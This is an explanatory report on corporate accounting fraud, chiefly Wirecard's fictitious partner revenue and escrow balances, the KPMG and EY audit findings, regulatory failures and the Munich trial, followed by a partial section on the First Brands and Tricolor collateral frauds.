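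The acquirer also takes a risk. If the store never delivers the goods, the shopper can demand the €100 back, which is known as a chargeback. If the store has gone out of business by then, the acquirer bears the loss. Acquirers therefore often hold back some of a merchant's money as security and charge more to businesses whose customers dispute many payments. Gambling and pornography sites are typical examples. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) places payments for such sites at the center of Wirecard's business.

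### A business run by other companies

Wirecard said that where it had no license, it referred merchants to local partners that acted as acquirers. Under this arrangement, which Wirecard called third-party acquiring, the partner would collect the merchant's fee, keep a commission and owe Wirecard the rest. The idea is plausible, since a company that finds customers for another can reasonably expect a share of the income.

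In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate allegations in the press. KPMG's *Über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020) reports that Wirecard had no contracts with the merchants that its partners supposedly served. Some of these merchants were said to be intermediaries that collected payments for smaller shops, so the shop where a customer had paid could be three companies away from Wirecard. Wirecard left it to the partners to check that the merchants existed, and did not ask for evidence of these checks.

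The partner business supplied most of Wirecard's reported profit. KPMG quotes *Financial Times* articles describing an internal spreadsheet from July 2017. According to the spreadsheet, the three partners brought in €541 million of revenue in 2016, just over half of the group's total. They also contributed €290 million, or 95%, of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, leaving about €15 million from the rest of the business.

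The Dubai partner alone accounted for €173 million of those earnings. It had supposedly processed €4.2 billion of the group's €62 billion in payments, yet earned Wirecard more than all the rest combined. KPMG analysed the accounts for 2016 to 2018 and confirmed that the subsidiaries dealing with the partners reported most of the group's operating profit, but cautioned that their share depended on how Wirecard divided its overheads among its companies. Charging most costs to other subsidiaries can make one business look unusually profitable, but it could hardly explain why merchants would pay such high fees.

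### One payment through the accounts

Suppose a shopper in Asia is said to have paid a merchant €1,000. The merchant's fee is €60. The partner keeps €20 of it and owes Wirecard the other €40. These proportions are close to those reported for the Dubai partner in 2016.

| Stage | What Wirecard records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The partner reports the payment | Revenue of €60, a cost of €20 and a claim on the partner of €40 | The partner's quarterly statement, sent by email |
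| The partner supposedly settles its debt | The claim falls to zero and an escrow account rises by €40 | A quarterly letter from the trustee |
| Wirecard publishes its accounts | Profit of €40 and cash of €40 | The trustee's letter to the auditor |

In an escrow account, a trustee holds money until certain conditions are met. Wirecard's reason for using one was that it had promised to compensate its partners for chargebacks and card-network fines, and the partners wanted cash as security. They could demand more security as they processed more payments, so the escrow balance was expected to grow with revenue. The need for security also explained why Wirecard did not withdraw the money.

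Under this arrangement, the reported profit never had to reach an account Wirecard controlled. Wirecard could not spend the fictitious cash, but it could pay its bills from its real business and from borrowing, including €1.4 billion it raised from bond investors in the autumn of 2019. Like Parmalat, it was borrowing heavily while it reported plenty of cash.

Each quarter the trustee of the escrow accounts sent a letter stating the new balance, and Wirecard's accounting staff booked the whole increase as a single sum. They did not track individual deposits, so nobody could match a deposit to the debt it was supposed to settle. KPMG found no differences between the booked amounts and the balances the trustee confirmed to the auditor, but this was almost inevitable because Wirecard had taken the amounts from the trustee's letters.

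Wirecard also counted the escrow balances as cash and cash equivalents, which a company should be able to use at short notice. KPMG doubted that the balances qualified, because Wirecard would have had to provide other security if it withdrew too much, and in 2016 it needed a partner's consent to withdraw anything. Wirecard produced a draft expert opinion defending its treatment for 2017 and 2018, and KPMG accepted that the rules left room for judgment. The classification mattered to investors because money tied up as security would have looked less reassuring than cash, though the question arose only if the money existed.

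### Documents that confirmed one another

For 2016 to 2018, Wirecard's books showed about €1 billion of payments from the partners into escrow and only €85 million into the group's accounts at its subsidiary Wirecard Bank. KPMG saw bank statements for the €85 million but only the trustee's letters for the €1 billion. The trustee, based in Singapore, had supposedly kept the money at a bank there. Wirecard said the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered its requests.

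A law firm in the Philippines then took over as trustee on the recommendation of the previous one. Wirecard could not show KPMG that it had checked the reliability of either trustee. Its management board formally approved the new one in February 2020, about three months after the handover, when there was still no new written contract. A company would normally check and approve a trustee, and sign a contract, before entrusting it with more than €1 billion.

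KPMG received copies of statements for four accounts at two Philippine banks. Each account opened with a deposit of €1,000 and received a second deposit on 16 December 2019. Wirecard did not appear in the statements, and KPMG could not connect the deposits to anything the partners had owed.

On 4 March 2020, KPMG's investigators visited one of the banks, where a branch employee told them the money belonged to Wirecard. Later that month both banks apparently confirmed this in letters to EY, Wirecard's auditor. KPMG wanted its own confirmations from the departments responsible for such requests, but the answers did not arrive in time, which KPMG attributed to the pandemic.

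Wirecard's checks on the partners' sales were no more independent. At meetings with the partners, its staff compared the partners' quarterly statements with figures from the partners' own computer systems and accepted differences of up to 5%. Wirecard told KPMG that it had kept no formal minutes of these meetings in 2016 and 2017. KPMG received minutes for those years from EY on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of its report, but KPMG had not tested whether documents delivered after 16 April were authentic.

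The most impressive evidence was a set of more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Wirecard said it could supply them because it had moved the partner business onto its own computer platform that year. KPMG compared the records with the partners' statements and found differences of no more than 0.017%. At that stage it had found no reason to seriously doubt the records, but it still planned to trace the payments into the escrow accounts and ask merchants to confirm a sample. Those were better tests, because if the business did not exist, somebody had also invented the records and made them match the statements.

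### Loans, purchases and circular payments

Besides reporting fictitious profits, Wirecard sent real money to its partners and to firms connected with them. In 2018 it gave two of the partners unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million. Its Singapore holding company lent another €115 million, also unsecured, to a firm that had belonged to the third partner's group.

The stated purpose of the loans to the two partners was to finance merchant cash advances, in which a merchant receives its card income early in return for a fee. KPMG asked which merchants had received the money but never got a list. It also saw no systematic analysis of whether the partners could repay the loans. Wirecard had told investors that its cash advances reached €400 million in early 2019, but in an internal memorandum it described such figures as roughly rounded estimates meant to indicate strategic direction.

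Wirecard had offered credit lines totalling €250 million to the same two partners that had paid the €85 million into Wirecard Bank. This weakens the €85 million as evidence of real sales, because the partners could have paid Wirecard with its own money, though it does not prove that they did.

A company can also create revenue by sending money in a circle, known as round-tripping. It pays an outside firm €1 million for software, and the firm pays another part of the group €1 million for services. The group reports €1 million of sales although it has no more cash than before. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that documents from Singapore appeared to describe such transactions, with money passing through outside companies to Wirecard's businesses in India. In the Singapore matters it reviewed, KPMG found a cluster of software contracts without economic substance. The amounts were small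 compared with the partner business.

Wirecard may also have overpaid for an Indian payments business it bought from a fund in 2015. Critics alleged that the fund was a middleman and that the price was inflated. Inflated purchases can hide losses, as they did at Olympus.

### What KPMG could not verify

After working on the case for six months, KPMG reported on 27 April 2020 that it could not confirm that the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed and was correct, or that it did not exist. It attributed this to weaknesses in Wirecard's organization and the partners' unwillingness to cooperate fully.

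| What KPMG wanted to check | What it received |
|---|---|
| Card transactions for 2016 to 2018 | No data |
| Contracts between partners and merchants | None |
| Escrow deposits for 2016 to 2018 | Balances in the trustee's letters, without bank statements |
| The real names behind 34 customers listed in leaked documents | No list for those years |
| Whether Wirecard had disclosed everything relevant | No final written assurance from the management board |

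The *Financial Times* had reported that eight of the 34 companies named as customers had closed before the sales attributed to them. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of other merchants, and that it had kept old labels to avoid the work of changing them. KPMG found that seven of the eight might have been inactive by 2017. Wirecard also gave KPMG lists of companies for 2019. Official registers included 32 of the 33, but registration did not show that any of them had used one of Wirecard's partners.

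Wirecard also delivered some documents months late, repeatedly postponed interviews with important employees, and supplied almost everything as electronic copies. For about 75% of the revenue, KPMG could at least partly test whether the partners' bills matched their contracts, but this only checked the arithmetic, so invented sales could pass as easily as real ones.

KPMG's cautious wording allowed for an innocent explanation, but its list of missing evidence was damning. A company that earned most of its profit from three partners should have been able to produce a merchant's contract or a bank statement. KPMG noted that its investigation required more proof than an ordinary audit. Still, its main obstacle was missing evidence, which more expertise in card payments would not have supplied.

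### The collapse in June 2020

The two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, told EY in mid-June that the documents about the escrow accounts were false. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that its auditor could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets. Its shares fell more than 60% that day. Markus Braun, who had run the company since 2002, resigned on 19 June.

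Both banks said publicly that Wirecard was not a customer. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on one of the documents. On 21 June, the governor of the Philippine central bank said that none of the missing money appeared to have entered the country's financial system. Wirecard conceded the next day that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

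Moechel reports that all the financial documents for the accounts were forged, and puts the losses of about 50,000 shareholders at €24 billion. That figure is close to Wirecard's peak stock market value, so it includes gains that many shareholders never made. Even those who lost their savings will probably receive nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

### The Munich trial

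Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. The charges include organized fraud, false accounting, market manipulation and breach of trust, and a conviction could bring up to 15 years in prison. The judges are using a loss figure of at least €747 million for sentencing. Braun's co-defendants are Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and is the prosecution's chief witness, and the former chief accountant. Jan Marsalek, the board member in charge of sales, fled in 2020 and is hiding in Russia.

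Braun denies all the charges. He says that the partner business was real and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others diverted the proceeds to foreign accounts without his knowledge. In May 2026 his lawyer asked the court to hear 75 more witnesses, including Marsalek. Moechel reports that she also wanted to call Calvin Ayre, an online gambling entrepreneur whose companies' payments had passed through Wirecard.

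Some points favor Braun. Bellenhaus has an obvious interest in helping the prosecution. Wirecard did process real gambling payments, though this does not show that the three partners handled any of them or owed Wirecard €1.9 billion. Braun also kept most of his fortune in Wirecard shares, which would have been foolish if he knew that most of the profit was invented, but owning them also gave him a strong reason to keep their price high.

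On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's theory speculation and thought it did not hold together. He said extensive inquiries had found no sign that the partner business existed and no evidence that anyone had embezzled its proceeds, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Bellenhaus has confirmed the main points of the indictment. If the court convicts the defendants, it could confiscate almost €39 million from Braun, more than €6 million from Bellenhaus and more than €600,000 from the chief accountant.

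The judges' remarks are not a verdict, and Braun may still persuade them that he was deceived. But the escrow accounts did not hold the reported cash, either because the business was invented and there was nothing to deposit or because, as Braun claims, thieves had sent the money elsewhere. Either way, the trustee's letters were false, and a genuine answer from the bank would have revealed it.

The court began the final phase of the trial in November, after 291 days of hearings, and set the defense a deadline, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for the verdict. As of 3 December, prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted, and Braun had asked for a full day for his final statement, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

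## Who warned about Wirecard and why its overseers sided with the company

Critics questioned Wirecard's accounts for 12 years before it collapsed. In 2008 an official of a German shareholders' association attacked its balance sheet. Wirecard hired EY to examine the criticism and then made EY its regular auditor. The authorities prosecuted two men who had not disclosed that they stood to gain if the shares fell. From then on, Wirecard could plausibly dismiss its critics as speculators.

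### Journalists and short sellers, 2015–2016

In April 2015 Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began a series called "House of Wirecard". One article pointed to an apparent gap of about €250 million between the money Wirecard was owed for processing payments and the money it owed. Another, in July, noted that sales had grown by a fifth each year while customers' unpaid bills had grown by more than a third. The first ratio in the M-score measures this pattern. Wirecard responded with letters from London lawyers and maintained that its critics did not understand the payments business.

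In February 2016 two short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, published a long report under the name Zatarra, accusing Wirecard of money laundering and other offenses. They cited a company that Wirecard had bought for €12.8 million and later sold back for about €0.1 million. EY's own researchers found that people involved in that deal later held senior positions at Senjo, the Singapore firm that was one of Wirecard's three main payment partners. Wirecard denied the allegations, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated the short sellers for market manipulation. There was reason to be suspicious of the short sellers, who had published anonymously and would profit if the shares fell, but the purchase and resale could be checked.

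### The warning from EY's Indian firm

A more credible warning came from within EY's network. The German parliament later appointed a team of auditors, led by Martin Wambach, to examine EY's working papers. Its report, Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss*, describes what happened after a partner at EY India spoke to the finance chief of Hermes, an Indian group that Wirecard had bought from a fund.

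In the early summer of 2016, EY's German auditors learned of four allegations:

- Senior Wirecard managers secretly owned part of the fund that had sold Hermes.
- Hermes was inventing sales so that the fund would receive a further payment of €110 million.
- Wirecard's chief accountant in Germany had given the instructions for this.
- The finance chief of Hermes had asked what personal payment the EY partner would expect for accepting the sales.

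A second EY India partner supported the account. EY's forensic specialists began to investigate. On 8 September Wirecard's finance chief, Burkhard Ley, offered to disclose his personal finances, but four days later he refused. Wirecard then failed for months to produce reliable data on the disputed sales.

On 29 March 2017 EY told the supervisory board that it would qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts, which would make its reservations public, unless Wirecard answered more than 20 open questions. On 4 April the forensic specialists reported signs that Hermes's profit had been deliberately increased. They had not finished investigating the other three allegations. The next day EY approved the group accounts without qualification.

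In the intervening week, EY had obtained mainly spoken and written assurances from Wirecard's executives. The chief accountant, whom the whistleblower had accused, was one of those who signed the written ones. EY also left its overall risk assessment at "moderate". It had asked good questions and could have withheld its signature, but it accepted assurances from the people under suspicion.

### Pav Gill and the Singapore inquiry

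In early 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, heard from a colleague that finance staff were planning to send money through outside companies and create false sales. Gill started an internal investigation, and in May an outside law firm, Rajah & Tann, reported preliminary evidence of forged documents and falsified accounts. Managers in Germany took over the inquiry. Jan Marsalek, the board member whose Asian business was under suspicion, helped oversee it, and Gill was pushed out that autumn.

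Gill took documents to journalists, and the *Financial Times* published the allegations on 30 January 2019. Wirecard called the article false and defamatory. In February Singapore police searched its offices. In March Wirecard published a summary of Rajah & Tann's findings and said they largely cleared the company, although some employees in Singapore might have committed crimes. It also sued the newspaper.

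EY investigated more than 20 issues arising from Gill's allegations, and its forensic specialists filed over 1,100 documents. EY mentioned the allegations in its opinion on the 2018 accounts but again did not qualify the opinion. The sums in the Singapore documents were small compared with Wirecard's total profit, which made it easier to treat the case as local misconduct.

On 15 October 2019 the *Financial Times* published spreadsheets and messages about the partner business, the main source of that profit. They included the list of 34 supposed customers that KPMG later tried to check. Wirecard rejected this report too, but its investors now wanted an independent investigation.

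### BaFin bans short selling

On 18 February 2019 BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. It had never before imposed such a ban to protect one company's shares. BaFin argued that sharp falls in Wirecard's share price threatened confidence in the whole market. Munich prosecutors had also passed BaFin a claim from Wirecard that speculators were preparing another attack.

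The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, approved the German regulator BaFin's ban on short selling Wirecard shares. Many investors took the ban as a sign that BaFin believed the company, although BaFin had not endorsed its accounts. The ban also discouraged short sellers, who had the strongest financial reason to look for fraud.

In April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, McCrum and Stefania Palma, for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, three months after Wirecard's collapse.

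BaFin had a duty to investigate market manipulation, which can affect a fraudulent company's shares too, but it could have pursued the suspected fraud just as urgently. It restricted Wirecard's critics less than three weeks after Gill's allegations appeared, while the examination of Wirecard's accounts was still unfinished when the company failed 16 months later.

### Two enforcers for one set of accounts

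The examination of Wirecard's accounts was slow partly because Germany divided the work between two bodies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association with a small staff, examined listed companies' accounts first, and companies cooperated voluntarily. BaFin could order an examination itself if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted FREP's work. In February 2019 BaFin asked FREP to look at Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018 and waited for the result.

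BaFin also supervised Wirecard's bank, but not the whole group, because it classified the parent as a technology company. So no public authority considered itself responsible for checking whether the partner business existed.

After the collapse, the European Commission asked ESMA to investigate. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found shortcomings at both BaFin and FREP. FREP had not selected Wirecard's accounts for examination early enough, given the warnings in the press. When it did examine them, it did not address the allegations adequately or show enough skepticism. BaFin and FREP also had different ideas of who should act on signs of fraud.

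BaFin could not thoroughly assess FREP's work, and strict secrecy rules may have kept the two from sharing what they knew. Teams within BaFin also coordinated poorly, according to EU Reporter's summary of ESMA's findings. ESMA doubted BaFin's independence because BaFin knew too little about its employees' shareholdings and reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that the ministry might have influenced its decisions.

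ESMA's 189-page review covered events from January 2015 to August 2020, according to ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* (2020). It examined only the enforcement of financial reporting, a scope that Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, called narrow in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*. The review left out, for example, the short-selling ban that ESMA itself had approved.

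### What Wambach's team found in EY's files

In the spring of 2021, Wambach's team worked with 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. The team did not judge any audit as a whole. It assumed that EY had not done any work that EY had not documented, which is normal in audit reviews but may understate the work done.

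EY understood how the partner business was supposed to operate. In March 2016 ten experienced auditors, including accounting specialists and a quality reviewer, wrote or approved parts of a detailed memorandum about it. EY knew the business had brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and about three-quarters of its operating profit in 2014. It also knew Wirecard might receive little or none of this money while the business kept growing.

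German auditing standards list signs of possible fraud, and Wambach's team found seven kinds in EY's own records:

| Warning sign | What EY's records showed |
|---|---|
| Unusual or complicated deals | The partners held several layers of security, although they had never reported a loss for which Wirecard had to pay |
| Little cash compared with sales | In 2018 only one partner paid Wirecard directly, a single sum of about €15 million |
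| Senior managers handling routine evidence | Marsalek personally wrote notes vouching for the partners |
| Doubts about managers' integrity | Important evidence arrived just before EY had to sign, or never arrived |
| Poor records | The partners' bills had no numbers, and payments could not be matched to them |
| Critical press reports | Journalists had questioned the accounts repeatedly since 2015 |
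| High profits from closely connected firms | Margins on the partner business rose while those at Wirecard's bank fell |

The last sign was especially odd because Wirecard did less of the work when a partner processed the payments. Wirecard explained that these merchants were riskier and paid higher fees. If so, some of them should have failed and left losses for Wirecard to cover, but EY repeated in its papers year after year that there had been no such losses.

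Wambach's team acknowledged that such signs are easier to see after a collapse. But under the standard, auditors were supposed to consider the signs together, and the team found no such analysis in the files for 2015 and 2016. EY had also left out the risk that managers would override controls, which the standard required it to assume.

### The partner nobody could find

One of these signs concerned PayEasy, Wirecard's partner in the Philippines, which accounted for about 13% of Wirecard's revenue in 2014. In March 2015 EY's German forensic staff could not establish that PayEasy existed as described, so they asked colleagues in the Philippines for help.

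A Philippine colleague visited the Manila address Wirecard had given and learned that PayEasy had moved out. The building's managers had no new address, PayEasy's website did not work, and its phone line was always busy. The companies regulator confirmed that PayEasy was registered but could not say whether it was still active. The latest document in the regulator's database was from 2011.

EY evidently took these questions to Wirecard. On 13 March, two hours after the Philippine colleague's latest message, a woman describing herself as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Marsalek and blamed missing records on a regional office that had not transferred its paper files. Marsalek forwarded the email to Ley, who forwarded it to EY, all within about half an hour. EY's files contain no independent check of her explanation, and EY concluded that it had "no objections".

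A payment offered as evidence of PayEasy's business was just as weak. On 30 December 2014 a Singapore company paid €23 million on PayEasy's behalf. An auditor wrote on the working paper that the payer was an unknown third party, but the file shows no further work on the payment.

Later figures should have renewed the doubts. In 2018 PayEasy reported revenue of €666 million and staff costs of only €267,000. Al Alam, the partner in Dubai, claimed hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue for 2016, but a credit agency put it at $3 million. Al Alam's summary for that year also contained an obvious arithmetic error. EY mostly received unaudited figures from the partners, and Wambach's team found no attempt to resolve these contradictions.

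### What EY accepted from the trustee

Each year EY obtained letters about the escrow accounts from a trustee in Singapore. The letters for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and its files do not show that it received them directly. A man who signed one of them also appeared in EY's research as company secretary of Senjo, one of the partners whose money the trustee was supposed to hold.

When Wambach's team opened the electronic files of two letters dated 2 December 2016 and moved the mouse over the signature or company stamp, the name "Oliver" appeared. Someone had inserted both images electronically, and in one letter they could be dragged around the page. Oliver Bellenhaus ran Wirecard's Dubai business, though the label alone does not prove who made the letters. An auditor reading a printout would not have seen the label, but could have seen the conflicting account details in other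 letters.

By December 2018 EY was asking Wirecard how it could show that the partner business was not a sham and that the trustee had the money. The following March the trustee visited Wirecard's headquarters and let EY look at bank statements, but EY received no copies. In April EY received a letter confirming the balances, dated the day after it arrived. Unlike earlier letters, this one gave no account numbers, and it did not name the bank.

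By then the balances were about €976 million, supposedly held at OCBC Bank in Singapore. EY relied on the trustee's letter even for a test that, under its own method, required tracing at least ten cash transactions. Wirecard's bookkeeping made the tracing impossible, but EY recorded the test as complete because the trustee had confirmed the total.

### Where a stricter audit would have led

EY could have asked merchants directly whether they used Wirecard's partners, and asked OCBC about the escrow accounts. It could also have examined the partners' computer systems or obtained another auditor's report on their controls. EY had obtained such reports on SIX Payment Services, a supplier to Wirecard's bank, so it knew the procedure.

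In 2018 Wirecard agreed to buy the payment software of Senjo and Al Alam for €6.5 million each. The technical descriptions in the two contracts were identical, and the name Senjo appeared six times on one page of Al Alam's contract. EY did not fully test the systems even after Wirecard had bought them.

Wambach's team wrote only that more work could have produced further signs of fraud. But it seems EY would have had to qualify its opinion years earlier if it had insisted on seeing merchants' contracts and bank statements for the escrow deposits. Wirecard could not supply these when KPMG later asked for them. An auditor can refuse an unqualified opinion because important evidence is missing, without proving fraud or discovering who lied.

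EY has some arguments in its defense. Auditors may generally assume that documents are genuine unless something suggests otherwise, and Wirecard's outside partners appeared to confirm its story. EY also made test purchases on merchants' websites and saw them appear in a partner's system, so Wambach's team accepted that some outside customers existed. According to The Irish Times, EY has said that fraudsters deceived it and that its staff acted professionally and in good faith. Deception is a good explanation for the false letters, but a much weaker one for why questions about them went unanswered.

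In spring 2023 Apas, Germany's audit supervisor, found that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies, banks or insurers as new audit clients. It also fined five individual auditors. EY said it regretted not discovering the fraud sooner and had learned from the case. Apas's own director had lost his job after trading Wirecard shares while Apas was investigating EY.

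### A supervisory board that grew too slowly

Large German companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board's members. Wirecard's supervisory board had only three members until 2016. Its chairman from 2008 to January 2020 was Wulf Matthias, a former banker. Tina Kleingarn, a former investment banker, joined in 2016 and resigned at the end of 2017, dissatisfied with how the company was run. The board did not set up an audit committee until 2019, after Wirecard had joined the DAX.

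The supervisory board knew about the Indian allegations. It had discussed them with EY in September 2016, and EY had sent every member its warning of 29 March 2017. At the meeting on 5 April, EY stated in its slides that managers had failed to address matters that might lead to a qualified opinion and could permanently endanger the company. EY also reported that its forensic investigation was unfinished. According to an auditor's handwritten notes, the chairman ended by saying he was pleased with the unqualified opinion.

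EY made it easier for the board to relax by dropping its threat without resolving the questions. But even without understanding card payments, the directors could have asked what had changed in a week, or hired their own investigators, as they did two and a half years later.

Thomas Eichelmann, a former finance chief of the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, joined Wirecard's supervisory board in June 2019 and led its new audit committee. That October the board hired KPMG, which became the first to investigate the partner business without Wirecard's managers in control, although it still depended on them for documents. On 22 April 2020 Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. Six days later it published KPMG's report, which listed the many things KPMG could not verify. Eichelmann, by then chairman, and the rest of the board kept Markus Braun as chief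 executive until June.

### Why they believed Wirecard

Complexity explains some of the outsiders' confusion, because Wirecard disclosed so little about its partners that an investor could hardly have worked out how much profit they supplied. But EY had described the business in detail and identified the missing evidence, so complexity does not explain EY's decisions. Although complicated bookkeeping made individual payments untraceable, an auditor could treat that as a finding in itself.

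National pride may have made politicians and regulators more sympathetic to Wirecard, a rare German technology success. Chancellor Angela Merkel promoted its plans in China in September 2019, months after the Singapore allegations. She later said she had not known of serious irregularities. There is little evidence that political pressure caused BaFin's decisions, and national pride would not explain why EY accepted an email forwarded by Marsalek.

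BaFin had firmer grounds for fearing manipulation, because the authorities had already prosecuted people for undisclosed bets against Wirecard. But BaFin doubted the critics' evidence because of their motives, and gave too little weight to Wirecard's own motive to deny that evidence.

The best explanation for why the auditor and the supervisory board sided with Wirecard is that they depended on its management. Executives chose the partners, supplied the documents, relayed answers and controlled when evidence arrived. EY also had a fixed date for publishing the accounts, and Wirecard could replace it as auditor. Forgery hid the true bank balances from both overseers, but they knew they lacked independent proof and for years did not insist on it.

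### The 2021 reform and investors' claims

Germany changed its system with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG), most of which took effect in July 2021. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has enforced the rules on listed companies' accounts. It can search offices, seize documents and tell the public that it is investigating a company. BaFin's employees face strict limits on trading shares.

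Listed companies must now have an audit committee, and their supervisory boards need one expert in accounting and another in auditing. Members of the committee can get information through its chair from senior staff below the management board. A company must change its auditor at least every ten years, although a similar rule in Italy did not expose the fraud at Parmalat. The FISG also raised the limit on an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at a listed company from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the limit for gross negligence.

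These liability rules mainly concern an auditor's duty to the company that hired it. Investors suing EY generally face a harder test. They have to show that it harmed them intentionally or acted so recklessly that a court can treat its conduct as equivalent to intentional harm. Lisa Paus, a Green member of parliament, said after hearing Wambach's findings that she could hardly imagine courts not finding gross negligence. Even a finding of gross negligence would not automatically entitle shareholders to compensation.

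Shareholders have little chance of recovering their money from Wirecard, because the Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2025 that their damages claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors in the insolvency. Wirecard's insolvency administrator is suing EY for about €1.5 billion, which would go to the creditors if he won.

Thousands of investors had hoped to settle the main questions about EY in a single test case before the Bavarian Supreme Court. In February 2025 the court excluded claims over EY's audit opinions from the case because the law governing test cases did not cover them. It did not decide whether EY was liable.

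## First Brands and Tricolor: loans allegedly secured on the same assets twice

First Brands, an Ohio maker of car parts, and Tricolor, a Texas company that sold cars on credit to people with poor credit records, both went bankrupt in September 2025. Neither was listed on a stock exchange. They had borrowed billions of dollars from banks and investment funds against collateral, meaning assets a lender can claim if the borrower does not repay. Prosecutors say each company pledged the same collateral to more than one lender. Several former executives of the companies have pleaded guilty, but First Brands' founder, Patrick James, denies fraud, and Tricolor's founder, Daniel Chu, is contesting the charges.

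### Borrowing against unpaid bills and car loans

A company that supplies a large retailer may wait three months to be paid. To get cash sooner, it can sell the retailer's unpaid bill at a discount to a finance company called a factor. Depending on the program, the retailer then pays the factor directly or pays the supplier, which passes the money on.

A company that lends to car buyers can get a similar advance through warehouse lending. A bank provides a credit line secured on the car loans, and the company can draw up to a set share of their value. The bank does not count loans that fail its tests, such as those whose buyers have stopped paying. When the company has made enough loans, it moves them to a trust that sells bonds to investors. The money from the bonds repays the bank, which gives up its claim on those loans.

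In both kinds of finance, the lender often works from a list of invoices or loans that the borrower has prepared.

### One invoice and two factors

Suppose a supplier delivers $100 of brake pads to a retailer that has 90 days to pay. The supplier sells the invoice to factor A for $95, then sells it again to factor B for $95. It collects the retailer's payment itself.

| | Factor A's records | Factor B's records | What happened |
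|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the supplier on day 1 | $95 | $95 | $190 |
| Invoices bought | $100 | $100 | One invoice for $100 |
| Received from the supplier on day 90 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Received by the supplier from the retailer | Not visible | Not visible | $100 |

Each factor has bought a genuine invoice from a real supplier and been paid in full and on time, which makes it more willing to buy the next one. The supplier is $100 short on day 90, but it can raise $95 by selling its next invoice a second time, leaving only $5 to find. That $5 charge amounts to about 21% a year. If the supplier borrows the charges too, the gap doubles in less than three and a half years, and the scheme fails when the factors stop buying.

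A car loan can be pledged twice in the same way. If a bank advances 80% of a $20,000 loan, the company gets $16,000. If the company puts the loan on two banks' lists, it gets $32,000 against an asset worth at most $20,000, and neither list contains a duplicate.

### First Brands' invoices and its borrowing outside the accounts

First Brands grew by buying other parts makers with borrowed money. It sold to retailers such as Walmart and AutoZone, according to WTOP's *Lawsuit says First Brands founder splurged on exotic cars and celebrity chefs* (2025). When it filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025, it had $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities.

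The law firm Nelson Mullins listed the main debts in *First Brands After Conversion* (2026). First Brands had about $6.1 billion of loans on its balance sheet, $2.3 billion borrowed through special-purpose entities, another $2.3 billion owed to factors, and $800 million of supply-chain finance, in which a financier pays a company's suppliers early. These figures cannot simply be added together because the company's filings classified the debts inconsistently.

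The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026) summarizes the indictment, which alleges that employees sold fictitious invoices to factors, inflated the amounts on others, and sold some invoices more than once. According to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Funds Sue First Brands Over $60 Million Receivables Sale* (2026), one group of funds says it paid more than $60 million for invoices that First Brands now says never existed. Charles Moore, who took over as chief executive, testified that in internal messages from 2022, employees had discussed creating "dummy invoices."

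Prosecutors say James also borrowed against First Brands' inventory through companies that he owned personally and that had no real business:

1. One of James's companies borrowed from a lender that specialized in inventory.
2. It used the money to buy parts from First Brands and pledged those parts to the lender.
3. The money passed through a separate collections company on its way to First Brands, so that it looked like payments from customers.

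The parts allegedly stayed on First Brands' balance sheet, where its senior lenders already had a claim on them, so two sets of lenders were relying on the same goods. The senior lenders regularly received First Brands' accounts, but these left out the borrowing by James's companies. Enron, as a listed company, had at least published a footnote about its related entities.

Lenders to these entities are now defending themselves too. First Brands sued one of them, Onset Financial, for $2.9 billion, and Onset says it was a victim of the fraud, according to Law360's *USA v. JAMES*. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Creditors Seek to Sue Aequum as Fraud ‘Enabler’* (2026) reports that unsecured creditors accuse another lender, Aequum, of at least "willful blindness" over a $44 million loan.

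### The founder's defense and the failed repayment plan

In April 2026 Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, identified 36 transfers totaling $720 million from First Brands to James or companies he controlled. The inquiry used up its $7 million budget before De Luca could finish, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Court-appointed examiner reveals findings in First Brands bankruptcy*.

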